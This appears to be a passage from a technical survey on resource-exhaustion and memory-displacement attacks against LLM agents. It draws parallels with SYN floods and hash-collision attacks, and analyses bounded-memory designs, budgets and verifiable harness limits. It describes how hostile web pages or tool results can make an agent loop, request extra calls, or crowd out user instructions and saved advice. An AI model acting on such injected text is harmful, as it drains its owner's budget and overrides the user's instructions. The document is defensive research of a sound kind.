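Lin and colleagues warn that rules based on recency or frequency may keep hostile entries and discard legitimate ones. They reason from how such rules work rather than from experimental results. The success rate that Dash and colleagues report is also of limited help here, because it counts planted entries, not the useful entries they displace.

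Under AdMem's rules, new entries could displace good advice. AdMem gives each piece of saved advice a usefulness score between 0 and 1, and ranks it by that score multiplied by its similarity to the current situation. New advice starts at 1 so that it has a chance of being retrieved. An older entry with a score of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.7 therefore ranks at 0.56, while a new, less relevant entry with a similarity of 0.6 ranks higher, at 0.6. AdMem later deletes entries that it seldom retrieves, so a steady supply of new entries could remove good advice that never failed by keeping it out of the search results.

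Several features of AdMem work against this. When an action fails, every entry the agent retrieved for it loses some of its score, so bad advice tends to end up with a low score. AdMem also merges entries that nearly always appear together, which limits the effect of duplicates. A second model writes the advice from the agent's own actions, so an outsider can influence the wording of the advice only indirectly. However, that model judges each action partly by its observed result, which a hostile tool may control.

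A harness could also record where each entry came from and reserve part of the store for entries based on the user's messages. Entries based on web pages or tool results could then displace only one another. This would keep them from crowding out the user's instructions, provided that the search also reserved places for those instructions in its results. A useful fact from a trustworthy web page could still be crowded out by other entries saved from outside sources.

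## How networks and operating systems handle state exhaustion

An agent that deletes its oldest memories first lets anyone who can create new entries push out useful ones. Internet servers had a similar weakness in the 1990s, and deleting old records was a poor defence there too. Engineers found better remedies for this and other kinds of resource exhaustion, and some also work for agents.

### SYN floods and SYN cookies

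Web and email servers commonly communicate over the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). A client opens a TCP connection by sending a message called a SYN. The server answers with a SYN-ACK, and the client completes the connection with an ACK. Traditionally, the server creates a record of the connection as soon as the SYN arrives, before confirming that the client exists. Eddy (2007) reports in *TCP SYN Flooding Attacks and Common Mitigations* that this record takes up over 1,300 bytes in one version of Linux.

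To protect its memory, the server limits how many half-open connections it stores for each service. Default limits ranged from about six to several dozen. In a SYN flood, an attacker reaches this limit by sending SYNs from false addresses, so the ACKs that would complete the connections never arrive. New clients then can't connect, although the server has plenty of memory left and its existing connections still work. Two security researchers noticed the weakness by 1994 but removed the paragraph about it from their book. Attack code appeared in a magazine in 1996, and by September of that year a SYN flood had disrupted an Internet provider's mail servers.

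Three simple fixes worked badly. Lengthening the list of half-open connections slowed down servers whose software could not search it efficiently. Deleting those connections sooner cut off some slow but legitimate clients, and an attacker could compensate by sending SYNs faster. If the list has room for 30 records, an attacker can keep it full with 30 SYNs every 75 seconds under a 75-second time limit, and needs only 30 every 15 seconds under a 15-second limit. Overwriting the oldest record works only if real clients complete their connections before the attacker can refill the list.

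With SYN cookies, the server stores no record until it receives a valid ACK. TCP already requires the server to send a 32-bit sequence number in its SYN-ACK, and the client's ACK returns this number increased by one. The server can therefore use the number to hold the information it would otherwise store. In the version Eddy describes, 5 bits come from a counter that advances every 64 seconds, 3 bits represent the largest packet the client accepts, and 24 bits are a secret function of the counter and both sides' addresses and port numbers. The server combines these with the client's sequence number. When an ACK arrives, the server recomputes the cookie and creates a record only if it matches. An attacker who used a false address never received the cookie, and has about a 1 in 16.8 million chance of guessing the 24 bits.

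A 32-bit cookie can't hold everything a server would normally record about a connection. It has three bits for packet size, which distinguish only eight sizes, and no room for most optional TCP features. Eddy considers the biggest drawback to be the loss of window scaling, which fast connections need for good performance. If the server is supposed to send the first data, as in email delivery, a lost ACK can also leave the client waiting for a server that has no record of the connection. Eddy therefore advises against turning cookies on by default. A server can instead keep a smaller record, 160 bytes rather than 736 in one implementation, and use cookies only when it has no room for more records.

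For an agent, the counterpart is a session record that the client stores and returns with each request. Codex already does this by resending the whole history to OpenAI, so OpenAI doesn't have to keep the conversation between calls. But the history may contain 100,000 tokens instead of 32 bits, and the server still needs KV cache for every token during the call.

The 2025 versions of the MCP specification do not require clients to hold session state. A tool server using HTTP may issue a session identifier, which the client must return with each later request. If the identifier only points to a record on the server, the server still has to store that record. The specification also allows a signed token as the identifier, so a server could put its session data in the token instead of storing it, much as with a SYN cookie. Later versions may handle sessions differently.

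A signature does not show that a record is current, so a client could return a validly signed record from before it spent its budget. The counter in a SYN cookie limits such reuse to a few minutes, which is enough for opening a connection but not for tracking spending. The server should keep the spending total itself, which takes very little space.

Client-held records can protect tool servers from clients that open many sessions and abandon them, but they don't help against a hostile web page, because the agent reads it during a valid session.

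### Chosen input and hash tables

Other attacks stay within the storage limits but use up processor time. Many programs store items in a hash table, which uses a function to assign each item to a bucket based on the item's contents. Normally the items spread across the buckets, so the program can find any of them quickly. If an attacker sends items that all land in one bucket, the program may have to compare each new item with every earlier one. For *n* items this takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, so the work grows quadratically, as it does for an agent that rereads its history.

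In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) chose inputs that collide in a program's hash table. The attacker must know the hash function, be able to choose or predict its input, and get enough of that input to the program. Crosby and Wallach tested the programming language Perl, the network monitor Bro and the web cache Squid.

| Program and task | Comparison input | Colliding input |
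|---|---|---|
| Perl 5.6.1: store 90,000 strings | Under 2 seconds | 6,506 seconds |
| Bro: process about 64,000 packets | 0.86 minutes | 44.5 minutes |
| Squid: load 143,000 web addresses | 10.55 minutes | 14.57 minutes |

Preparing the attack on Perl took about an hour of processor time. In a live test, colliding packets sent to Bro at less than the speed of a dial-up modem made it miss 71% of its traffic, so an intruder could have used them to hide another attack. Squid slowed down much less, so collisions do not always cause a serious failure.

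Crosby and Wallach recommend universal hashing. When a program starts, it picks a secret random key that determines its hash function. As long as the attacker does not know the key, the chance of a collision for any two inputs is below a small, known value. In a speed test, one such function processed 33 MB per second, compared with 50 MB for a very simple, unprotected function. Two Perl scripts that did little besides hash-table operations ran within 10% of their original speed.

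Size limits can also help. The Apache web server accepts at most 100 header fields per request by default, too few for quadratic growth to matter. But a limit that protects memory may still allow too much computation. One researcher told Crosby and Wallach that 400 packets per second could overload a four-processor Linux server through a table that already had a size limit.

A tool result that makes an agent reason for a long time has a similar effect, since a small amount of text causes a large amount of work. Another older remedy is a client puzzle, a computation that the client must complete before the server does heavy work. Crosby and Wallach think puzzles may suit operations that always require heavy computation, such as decryption, but not those that are slow only because of a poor algorithm. Puzzles seem poorly suited to LLM agents, even though running a large model always requires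 heavy computation, because the client is usually the honest user. The user would have to solve the puzzle, while the attacker who wrote the hostile page would do no extra work.

### Charging the right party

A server can also limit the damage by tracking who causes the work. In *Resource Containers*, Banga, Druschel and Mogul (1999) found that operating systems of the time did this poorly. They counted resource use by process, meaning a running program, but a single web server process could handle thousands of connections. The kernel, the core of the operating system, also did much of the network processing and often attributed it to whichever process was running when a packet arrived.

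A resource container tracks the resources used by one activity, such as serving one client. The kernel counts all work for that activity against its container, including the kernel's own work, and uses the container's priority and limits to decide what runs next. Containers can be nested, so an administrator can limit a whole group of activities and let the server divide the group's share.

In one experiment, Banga and colleagues ran programs that generate web pages on demand, each of which needed about two seconds of processor time. With four running at once, the server's output of stored pages fell to 44% of its maximum. When a container limited the programs to a combined 30% of the processor, that output stayed almost constant, even with five running.

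In a test of a SYN flood, an unmodified server delivered almost no pages to legitimate clients at 10,000 SYNs per second. The modified server assigned connection requests from the attacking addresses to a low-priority container and kept about 73% of its normal output, even at 70,000 SYNs per second. It lost the rest because it had to receive each packet before it could identify the sender.

Container operations took only 1 to 3 microseconds each, compared with 338 for a typical web request. Programming was the larger burden. Banga and colleagues wrote 820 lines of code for the containers and added or changed another 6,550 to make the kernel use them. Their defence against SYN floods also requires the network to block false sender addresses, since otherwise the attacker can appear to be someone else.

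An agent's harness could attribute work to the source of each piece of text. In the earlier example of a 20,000-token web page, less than a quarter of the page's cost comes from the call that first reads it, and the rest comes from later calls. If the harness attributed each call to the tool used just before it, it would assign most of that remaining cost to other tools. To attribute the page's cost correctly, the harness would have to record where the text came from and split the input cost of every later call among the sources of its text.

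The harness also needs a rule for what counts as one source. An attacker can get around per-source limits by publishing pages under many domain names, much as a SYN flood uses many false addresses. A single shared limit for all unfamiliar websites would prevent this, but one hostile page could then use up the allowance for the others.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for running agents that gives each agent process a budget, arranges these budgets in a hierarchy, and labels data with its sources. The labels control where the data may go. To charge by source, the system would also have to connect the labels to the budgets.

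### Memory and loops with fixed limits

The seL4 kernel keeps its own memory from growing by never allocating any for itself after start-up. According to the *seL4 Reference Manual* (Grosvenor and Walker, 2026), seL4 first sets aside space for its own code, data and stack (the area that tracks unfinished function calls). It then gives all remaining memory to the first application, which can pass parts of it to others. A contributor to the online discussion *seL4 what exactly is in the kernel* explains that the stack can have a fixed size because the kernel contains no recursion (functions that call themselves) and its calls can nest only to a finite depth.

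When an application requests something the kernel must keep a record of, such as a new thread, the application supplies the memory for that record. Each record has a fixed size once it exists, and the request fails if the application doesn't have enough memory. An application that keeps requesting threads therefore runs out of its own memory, not the kernel's. Grosvenor and Walker write that this prevents many denial-of-service attacks, though applications can still exhaust their own share.

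This leaves application programmers to manage the kernel's data structures as well as their own, decide how to divide the memory, and handle errors when it runs out. They must also remove every reference to the records stored in a region before they can reuse it.

Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory set similar restrictions for whole programs in *The Power of Ten* (2006), his rules for safety-critical code. They ban recursion, ban allocating memory after initialisation, and require every loop to have a fixed upper limit that a checking tool can verify, except loops meant to run forever. A developer can then work out the maximum memory the program will need. However, developers must choose the largest case in advance, leave memory idle when the input is smaller, and decide what happens when it is larger.

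For agents, the server could reserve cache for the longest allowed context before it accepts a request. This prevents a growing request from taking memory that another one needs, but the server handles far fewer requests at once. For example, a server with room for 200,000 tokens can handle only two requests at once if it reserves 100,000 tokens for each. If each request uses only 5,000 tokens, the server could have handled forty by allocating memory as needed.

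Reserved memory protects other customers better than it protects the owner of an attacked agent. On seL4, a program that makes too many requests uses up its own memory. But when an agent fetches a hostile web page, the text uses up the agent's allocation instead of the attacker's.

The harness can apply the rule about loops by setting a fixed limit on model calls. If each call and each tool also has a time limit, the loop will always end, though the agent may not have finished the task.

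### When the model decides how much work to do

A SYN makes the server create one record of known size, so an attacker has to send twice as many SYNs to fill twice as much space. With hash collisions, processing time grows faster than the input, but a programmer can still calculate the worst case from the code. An agent's workload depends on how the model responds to the text, so one short tool result may lead to no extra calls or to hundreds.

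Universal hashing does not carry over to LLM agents. A program can use a secret key to assign items to buckets because the assignment doesn't change what lookups return. A model, however, has to respond to the meaning of a text, and the attack works through that meaning. Keeping the choice of model secret may offer some protection, since the attack text that Li and colleagues optimised for one model worked much less often on two others. But this protection is much weaker than Perl's, where strings that took 6,506 seconds in one version took less than two in another. The handwritten attack by Zhou and colleagues required no knowledge of a model's internals.

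Charging by source also becomes less reliable. The harness can count how many tokens a web page contributes to each input and how often the agent calls each tool, so it can correctly charge an attacker's tool for the repeated calls it requests. But if a page makes the model reason longer for the rest of the run, no simple count shows how much of that reasoning the page caused. The harness would have to rerun the task without the page, and even then the difference could be partly due to chance.

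Hard limits on reply length and the number of calls still work, because the harness and the provider can enforce them whatever the model outputs. They are harder to choose than in an ordinary program, where a loop over an array of 1,000 items needs 1,000 steps, because an agent's task has no fixed number of steps. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, a limit high enough for 99% of them to finish would also let an attacker make a median session 74 times as long.

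### When the cost comes after the call

seL4 knows the size of a record before it creates one, so it can check whether the memory is available. A harness can count the input tokens before a call, but can't know how long the reply will be. It can reserve enough money for the longest possible reply, which preserves the guarantee but ties up much more than most calls need. With a maximum of 16,384 output tokens and a price of $10 per million, the reservation for output is about 16 cents. A 500-token reply costs half a cent.

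Khan found that a cautious estimate typically reserved four to six times the actual cost. Khan also excludes reasoning models from the spending guarantee, because some providers bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit does not cover, so even a reservation based on the longest reply can be too small.

Resource containers don't require an advance estimate of resource use, because usage is charged to them as it happens. This works well for processor time, since the kernel can give an activity less later if it uses too much now. Banga and colleagues' prototype guaranteed fixed shares only over periods of tens of seconds or longer. Money doesn't become available again in the same way, so a harness that only adds up costs afterwards can stop the next call but cannot undo an overrun. Charging afterwards is still useful for deciding which tools to trust and how to divide the remaining budget.

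### When instructions and hostile data share a memory

seL4 keeps the kernel's memory separate from that of applications, and an application can use only the memory it has explicit permission for. An agent's context has no comparable division. The harness can assign separate quotas to the user's messages, tool results and notes, but the model reads them all together as one text.

The quotas still stop one kind of content from crowding out another, so a long web page would no longer push the user's instructions out of the context, but a short page can still influence the agent. A one-sentence request for another check fits within almost any quota, and may use more compute than a long article that the model reads once and ignores. Zhang's system has permissions, budgets and source labels, but Zhang explicitly does not claim that it prevents untrusted text from changing the model's plan.

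Limits that a program enforces outside the model are much less exposed to this problem. A hostile page may cause the model to request a hundred calls, but a harness that allows fifty will reject the rest. The permission system of Fei and colleagues is also much less exposed because it reads only the user's messages.

### When dropping state changes what the agent does

Dropping a half-open connection affects only one client, which can usually try again. Dan Bernstein's DNS server, which Crosby and Wallach also examined, had a similar safe fallback. If it had to search more than 100 entries in one hash bucket, it treated the lookup as a cache miss and could then ask another server.

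An agent that drops part of its history may continue the same task differently, for instance by breaking a rule that the summary left out, as in Chen's experiments. Overwriting old entries is therefore a much weaker remedy for agents than for servers, even without an attacker. SYN cookies also discard information, but their designers could predict that connections would lose certain features and still work. Nobody can predict the effects of summarizing an agent's history in the same way, because the detail that matters may depend on a request the user hasn't made yet.

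An exact copy stored outside the context, much like the client-held record, prevents permanent loss, but the harness still has to put standing rules back into the context.

Stopping an agent at a fixed limit can also cause harm. An agent that reaches its last permitted call may have moved half the files in a project without updating the programs that use them. Dropping a half-open TCP connection does no such damage, because the client and server haven't exchanged any application data yet. Refusing work before it starts is still safe for both. An agent's harness would have to refuse before the first action that changes anything, and make sure enough budget remains to finish or undo any change it allows.

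## What bounded state can guarantee

A harness can refuse a task before it starts only if it knows the maximum resources the task could use. Many agent designs are described as having bounded memory, but they limit different things.

### Three meanings of "bounded"

An agent has a bounded context if each model call reads at most a fixed number of tokens. It has bounded storage if everything it keeps between steps, including files, notes and logs, has a fixed maximum total size. It does bounded work if a whole run processes at most a fixed number of tokens.

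Limiting the context does not limit storage, because an agent that reads 10,000 tokens per step can still write a new file at every step. Even if both are limited, the agent can do an unlimited amount of work. For example, an agent that keeps only a 1,000-token note can call a tool, get an error, write the same note again and retry forever. Its context and storage never grow, but its owner pays for every call.

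Limiting work also limits how much the model itself can write during a run. Storage use can still grow, because a tool can write far more than the model does and files can accumulate over many runs.

### Fixed context with growing files

*InfiAgent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps an agent's plans, notes and results in files. At each step, the harness rebuilds the context from the last ten actions and a snapshot of the workspace. When the agent needs something from a long document, a tool starts a separate model process that reads the document and returns only the answer.

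They tested this on a list of 80 academic papers. The agent had to read and summarise each one, and its score was the number of summaries that contained something beyond the title and other catalogue details. The table gives averages over repeated runs, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets.

| Model | InfiAgent | Same model with a compressed history instead of files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 80.0 (80–80) | 27.7 (11–77) |
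| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 (80–80) | 21.1 (20–25) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.1 (15–80) | 3.2 (1–7) |

Claude Code, using the same Claude model, averaged 29.1 and ranged from 11 to 80. It could finish the list but often stopped early or skipped papers. This is good evidence that files help an agent keep track of its progress in a long, repetitive job, though the score does not measure summary quality. On DeepResearch, a benchmark of research reports, InfiAgent scored 41.5 with the 20-billion-parameter model. The best system listed, which used GPT-5, scored 52.4.

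InfiAgent's context has a fixed size only if the harness also caps the length of each action's result and of the workspace snapshot. The number of recent actions is constant, but one action could include a very long result, and the snapshot describes a workspace that keeps growing. The separate reading processes also use many tokens outside the main context. If each paper has 15,000 tokens, reading all 80 once takes 1.2 million tokens.

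Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MEMEX(RL)*, give an explicit formula for the context. Their agent, Memex, moves its history into an archive and keeps a short summary with an index. It can later reopen any archived block and read the exact text. If the summary has at most τ tokens and the agent reopens at most *B* blocks of at most *L* tokens each, the working context is at most

τ + *BL*.

With τ = 300, *B* = 4 and *L* = 1,000, that is 4,300 tokens, however long the history becomes.

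However, this formula counts only the summary and the reopened blocks. The agent's loop also adds its reasoning and every new tool result to the context, and keeps them until the model triggers compression, so the bound does not cover a long result from a hostile tool. In the experiments, the harness instructed the model to stay below 8,000 tokens, but the peak was 16,934 before training and 9,634 afterwards. The training penalised overruns and made them smaller but did not prevent them.

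The same training raised the success rate on simulated household tasks from 24.2% to 85.6%. The baseline was Memex without the training, not an agent that keeps its full history. The tasks also favoured using the archive, since the agent could look around only once to learn the names of locations. After training, the agent compressed its context about half as often and reopened blocks about six times as often. The experiment shows that a model can learn to use an archive well, but not that an archive works better than a long context.

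### Agents trained to keep a small memory

Other designs discard old material instead of archiving it. *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu et al., 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning. At each turn, the model writes a new internal state that combines its previous state with new information, and the harness deletes older material.

In the tests, MEM1 had to research and answer the questions in each set together. The table compares it with a model twice its size that kept the full history. "Correct" means the average number of exact answers per set.

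| Questions in the set | MEM1: correct | MEM1: peak tokens | Qwen2.5-14B, full history: correct | Qwen2.5-14B: peak tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.709 | 640 | 0.732 | 1,560 |
| 8 | 1.87 | 801 | 1.55 | 4,470 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 1,040 | 0.567 | 3,840 |

With 16 questions, MEM1 answered 3.5 times as many correctly as the larger model, and its peak token use was about a quarter as high. But it still answered only about 2 of the 16 correctly, barely more than it did with eight questions. The larger model's context never came close to filling a modern context window, so its poor result reflects trouble with long tasks rather than a lack of space. The larger model also had no special training for the task.

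Deleting old material made almost no difference to one untrained 7-billion-parameter model's score with two questions, but raised it from 0.165 to 0.396 with 16 questions. On a shopping test, the same method cut GPT-4o's average reward from 25.5 to 13.8, while a version of MEM1 trained for shopping scored 70.9 with a peak of 810 tokens. Deletion can therefore work very well when a model is trained for the task, but imposing it on an existing model may do serious harm.

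MEM1 learns to keep its state small, but its peak still rose from 640 to 1,040 tokens as the sets grew. In the tests, a limit of 6 or 20 turns bounded the total work.

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) caps an agent's memory at 1,024 tokens. The agent reads a document in chunks of 5,000 tokens and replaces its memory after each chunk. The question, chunk, memory and reply together fit in a window of about 8,000 tokens.

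The 7-billion-parameter version of MemAgent answered 81.3% of questions correctly on texts of 7,000 tokens and 71.9% on texts of 3.5 million. The accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model built for million-token windows fell from 60.2% at 7,000 tokens to zero at 896,000. MemAgent had an advantage because the test texts came from the same generator as some of its training data. It also received the question before the text, so it could select what to keep.

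A text of 3.5 million tokens requires 700 chunks, and at about 8,000 tokens per call, the agent processes up to 5.7 million tokens. A text ten times as long would need ten times as many calls, so an attacker who controls a document's length can still control the bill, even though the context and memory stay the same size.

Newer designs also limit what the agent carries forward. In *MemPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent keeps only its previous step, including a memory written at that step. Training rewards a memory according to how likely the model is to produce the correct answer from it. Li and colleagues report that MemPO beat the best earlier method by 7.1 points on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, with 73% fewer tokens. *MemTrain* (2026) describes an agent that updates a fixed-length memory at every turn.

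Most of these results come from questions with short answers that a program can check. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *MemGym* that existing benchmarks mainly test whether chat assistants remember personal information, and that systems developed on them transfer poorly to coding and web navigation. A coding agent with a memory of 1,000 tokens might do much worse than MEM1 did.

| Design | Context at each step | Everything stored | Total work |
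|---|---|---|---|
| InfiAgent | Fixed, if the harness caps the snapshot and each action | Files grow | No limit |
| Memex | Depends on when the model compresses | Archive grows | Limited by the number of steps, outside the archive |
| MEM1 | Nearly constant in tests, but not enforced | Same as the context | Limited by the number of turns, if each turn has a size limit |
| MemAgent | About 8,000 tokens | 1,024-token memory, plus the document | Grows with the document |

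### A limit on the whole run

To guarantee a maximum for the whole run, the harness needs to enforce three conditions:

- The agent carries at most *S* tokens from one step to the next, including its instructions.
- Each step adds at most *I* tokens of new input, and the model writes at most *O* tokens.
- A run has at most *T* steps.

Each step then processes at most *S* + *I* + *O* tokens, so a run processes at most

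*T*(*S* + *I* + *O*).

This holds for every possible input, because none of the conditions depends on what the text means or how the model responds to it.

With *S* = 16,000, *I* = 4,000, *O* = 2,000 and *T* = 100, the maximum is 2.2 million tokens. A single call handles at most 22,000, which take up about 7.2 GB of KV cache at 327,680 bytes per token, the figure for the 80-layer model in the first section. A server with 400 GB for the cache can therefore admit 55 sessions without ever running out. If it had to reserve space for a full million-token window for each session, it could admit only one.

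The harness has to bring the state back to *S* tokens after every step, which a program can do by deleting or replacing part of it. Here, the model cannot rewrite the whole state in one reply, because the state can have 16,000 tokens and a reply only 2,000. If the harness calls the model again to summarise the state, that call has to count as a step.

The guarantee can still allow a large amplification factor. A task that normally takes five full steps uses 110,000 tokens, and an attacker who stretches it to 100 steps raises this to 2.2 million, or 20 times as much.

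### Work that escapes the count

Hidden reasoning can push *O* past its limit. As Khan noted, some providers bill for reasoning tokens that the output limit does not cover. If the model produces 20,000 tokens per step instead of 2,000, the run can use 4 million tokens, and the server can safely admit only 30 sessions.

Sub-agents can raise the total further. If each of the 100 steps may start a sub-agent with the same limits, the maximum rises to 222 million tokens. If those sub-agents may each start 100 of their own, it rises to 22 billion. The harness can prevent this by counting every sub-agent's steps towards the original *T*. This matters in systems like InfiAgent, where the main agent sees only a short answer from a document reader, however much the reader processed. Sub-agents that run at the same time also need separate space in the KV cache.

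The token limits also do little to bound disk use. In the example, the model can write at most 200,000 tokens, which is less than a megabyte of ordinary text, but one short command can download a 10 GB file. Logs may keep growing after the task ends, and the agent that Luo and colleagues found filling its disk never deleted its downloads. A disk quota must therefore cover files and logs from all runs together.

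A 50-token command might start a program that runs for a week or calls a paid service. Each tool needs its own limits on time, memory and spending, and those limits must cover any work the tool leaves running after it returns a result.

A capacity guarantee keeps the server from running out of memory, but it doesn't ensure that honest users can get a session. An attacker who can open sessions may take all 55 places. The server would stay within its 400 GB by refusing any more, and honest users would have to wait. Per-customer limits can help, with the weaknesses described earlier.

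### Reserving for the worst case or overcommitting

Zhou and colleagues point out in *MEM1* that reserving GPU memory for growing contexts often wastes a lot of it. An operator can instead overcommit, which means admitting more sessions than would fit if they all reached their maximum size.

Suppose each session needs 22,000 tokens of cache 10% of the time and 5,000 tokens otherwise, or about 2.2 GB on average. On average, 150 sessions then use 329 GB of the 400 GB cache. If the sessions reach their maximum independently, the total exceeds 400 GB only about 0.1% of the time. By accepting an occasional interruption, the operator can serve nearly three times as many users as it could by reserving the maximum for every session.

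An attacker can make the sessions reach their maximum together. The cache overflows once 28 of the 150 sessions reach it, and if all 150 read the same hostile page, they could need 1,081 GB. The 0.1% is therefore a reasonable estimate for honest use but not a guarantee under attack. Honest sessions can also peak together, for example when many people start work at nine.

The operator could combine the two methods. Reserving the maximum for 40 sessions takes 288 GB, and other sessions can share the remaining 112 GB if their users accept interruptions. The reserved sessions keep their guarantee as long as the others cannot use the reserved memory.

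Reducing the maximum *S* from 16,000 to 8,000 also makes each reservation smaller, so the server can guarantee space for 87 sessions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse the agent performs with half the state.

### The case for large windows and unlimited storage

There are good reasons to give an agent much more memory. It often cannot tell in advance which details it will need, and disk space is cheap. InfiAgent's growing files made a large difference to its results, and GPT-4o did much worse on shopping tasks when the harness deleted its history. MEM1 and MemAgent outperformed full-history models, but those models are old, so the comparisons are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

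Too little memory can even increase the total work. Zhao and colleagues prove this for a family of calculations in which the agent needs earlier results again in a different order. If the problem has size *n* and the context and persistent memory can together hold *M* results, the number of model calls grows in proportion to

*n*²/*M* + *n*.

With *n* = 10,000, this expression equals 20,000 when *M* is 10,000 and 110,000 when *M* is 1,000. An agent that cannot store a result has to recompute it. In the capacity argument, a smaller *S* may therefore require a larger *T*, and if *T* is fixed, the task may fail.

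Their theory also supports small contexts for some tasks. When each step needs only the result of the previous one, sending only that result makes the total input grow linearly with the number of steps instead of quadratically. The best context size depends on which earlier results the task needs again.

The effect of a memory limit also depends on the model. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn short guidelines from their own past runs. DeepSeek-V3.2's task completion rate rose by 9.5 percentage points with its full set of 191 guidelines. The paper found that a strong model keeps improving as the set grows, so a limit chosen for a weaker model could hold back a stronger one.

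Prompt caching further weakens the financial argument for a small state. In the first section's 100-call run, the agent keeps everything and its input costs $6.31 with perfect caching. Suppose another agent sends 16,000 tokens per call and rewrites all but the first 4,000 each time, so only those stay cached. It sends 1.6 million tokens instead of 10.3 million, but its input still costs about $6.20 at the same Opus prices. The smaller state saves much more on longer runs. At 200 calls, its input costs $12.40, compared with $22.61 for the agent that keeps everything.

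These arguments support generous limits, but none of them requires unlimited storage. A disk quota of 1 GB could hold roughly 250 million tokens of text, far more than the databases that Chang and colleagues measured for research sessions. If the 191 guidelines average 50 tokens each, they total less than 10,000 tokens and fit within the example's *S*. Even an agent with a million-token window is guaranteed to process at most 100 million tokens if it can make only 100 calls. That is about 45 times the earlier maximum, which may be too much for the owner to risk.

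GPU memory is much scarcer than disk space, so the most sensible design for long jobs seems to be a moderate context with a large but finite file store, provided the agent can find what it needs in the files.

### What a verifier can check

Bounded memory also lets us prove some things about an agent's behaviour. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a run as a trace, a sequence of what the agent received and did at each step. It classifies agents by the memory that can influence their later decisions.

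| Memory | Possible traces | Can a program decide whether the agent can reach a forbidden state? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed maximum size | Regular language | Yes |
| A stack of unlimited depth, where the agent can use only the top item | Context-free language | Yes |
| Unlimited storage that it can read and write anywhere | Recursively enumerable language | Not in general |

A regular language is one that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them, so a verifier can eventually check every reachable state by following the rules. An agent with unlimited storage can carry out any computation, and no program can verify every such agent. The same is true of several agents with bounded memory if they share an unlimited store.

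Koohestani and colleagues use a flight-booking agent as an example. The verifier might check whether the agent can ever book a flight without the user's confirmation. Suppose the harness records five yes-or-no facts: whether it has a destination, a date and a budget, whether the user has confirmed, and whether the agent has booked. These give at most 32 states, which a program can check almost instantly. If the harness permits a booking only after confirmation, and only the user can confirm, no web page can make the agent skip confirmation.

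The proof assumes that the agent receives and sends only a finite set of symbols, and that the verifier's model includes everything that affects which actions the harness permits. An agent's full text has far too many possible values to check directly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 16,000-token state has about 10^80,000. In practice, the verifier has to check the harness, which is the small program around the LLM, and assume that the LLM may choose any action the harness permits. The result then does not depend on whether an attacker has persuaded the LLM.

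Koohestani and colleagues also show how to calculate the probability of reaching a forbidden state. This requires probabilities for the model's choices, which an attacker may be able to change. Their framework can instead leave uncertain outcomes open and calculate the highest probability of reaching the forbidden state across all of them, which is safer under attack.

A regular language can still contain traces of any length. The agent that keeps rewriting the same 1,000-token note has a finite number of states but can run forever. A verifier can find this loop, and the harness can prevent it with a step counter. If the booking agent may take at most 20 steps, the counter has 21 values and the model has at most 672 states. The verifier can then prove that every run ends.

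### Limiting the messages themselves

An agent can also get stuck before the model reads a message, if the program that interprets the message never finishes. *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) presents a language for messages between agents that prevents this. The language has eight basic message types, such as telling and asking, and agents can define new types while they run, each with a template that turns it into basic messages.

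A template that includes itself, directly or through other templates, could expand forever, so CBCL forbids such cycles and expands each message only once. It allows at most 64 levels of nesting, 8,192 characters after expansion and one second for checking a new definition. At four characters per token, the longest expanded message has about 2,000 tokens, which fits within the example's *I*.

O'Connor used Lean 4, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument, to check proofs that the parser stops on every input and that processing always ends with either a valid message or an error. The proofs also show that adding new message types does not make the language harder to recognise in principle. O'Connor extracted a working parser from the verified code. The fuller implementation is a separate Rust program, which O'Connor tested against the formal version. The one-second limit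 relies on the Rust program's clock.

The parser's running time can still grow with the length of the message, so a receiver also needs a maximum message size. The guarantee also stops applying once the message reaches the agent. CBCL messages can contain ordinary sentences, so the harness needs a limit on the agent's steps even when every message is short and easy to parse.

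## What a bounded memory must forget

Limiting an agent to *S* tokens of carried state protects capacity, but the agent then has to discard most of a long history, usually before it knows which parts it will need. A fixed memory can hold only a finite number of different contents, while the number of possible histories keeps growing, so eventually two different histories leave the memory with the same contents and the agent can't tell them apart. If the answer to a later question depends on which history occurred, the agent will be wrong in at least one of the two cases, even with a better model.

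### The chance of recalling one block

Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, prove a bound on this loss. Suppose a history contains *N* blocks, each an independent string of *k* random bits, and the agent compresses it into a memory of at most *B* bits. Someone then picks a block at random and asks for an exact copy. The chance that the agent can produce it is at most

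*B*/(*Nk*) + 1/*k*.

The proof adds up the information that the memory holds about each block. Because the blocks are independent, the total is at most *B* bits. By Fano's inequality, a standard result linking information to error, an agent that gets a block wrong with probability *p* must hold at least *k* − 1 − *pk* bits about it. Summing this over all *N* blocks and dividing by *Nk* gives the bound.

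With *N* = 1,000, *k* = 256 and *B* = 25,600, the history has 256,000 bits and the memory has room for a tenth of them. The bound is 0.1 + 0.0039, or about 10.4%. Storing 100 blocks exactly and ignoring the other 900 achieves 10%, so any other summary could add at most about 0.4 percentage points. The blocks could be checksums of 1,000 files, which no summary can shorten. A memory of this size is about 1,500 tokens for a model with a vocabulary of 150,000.

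Real histories are redundant, so an agent can often do much better. Log lines reuse the same phrases, and a new version of a file repeats most of the old one. If only 20 bits of each block are unpredictable, all 1,000 blocks need 20,000 bits and fit in the memory. Many questions also don't require an exact copy, and an agent that knows its task can keep what it is likely to need, as MemAgent did when it received the question before the text.

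### Tasks that need little state

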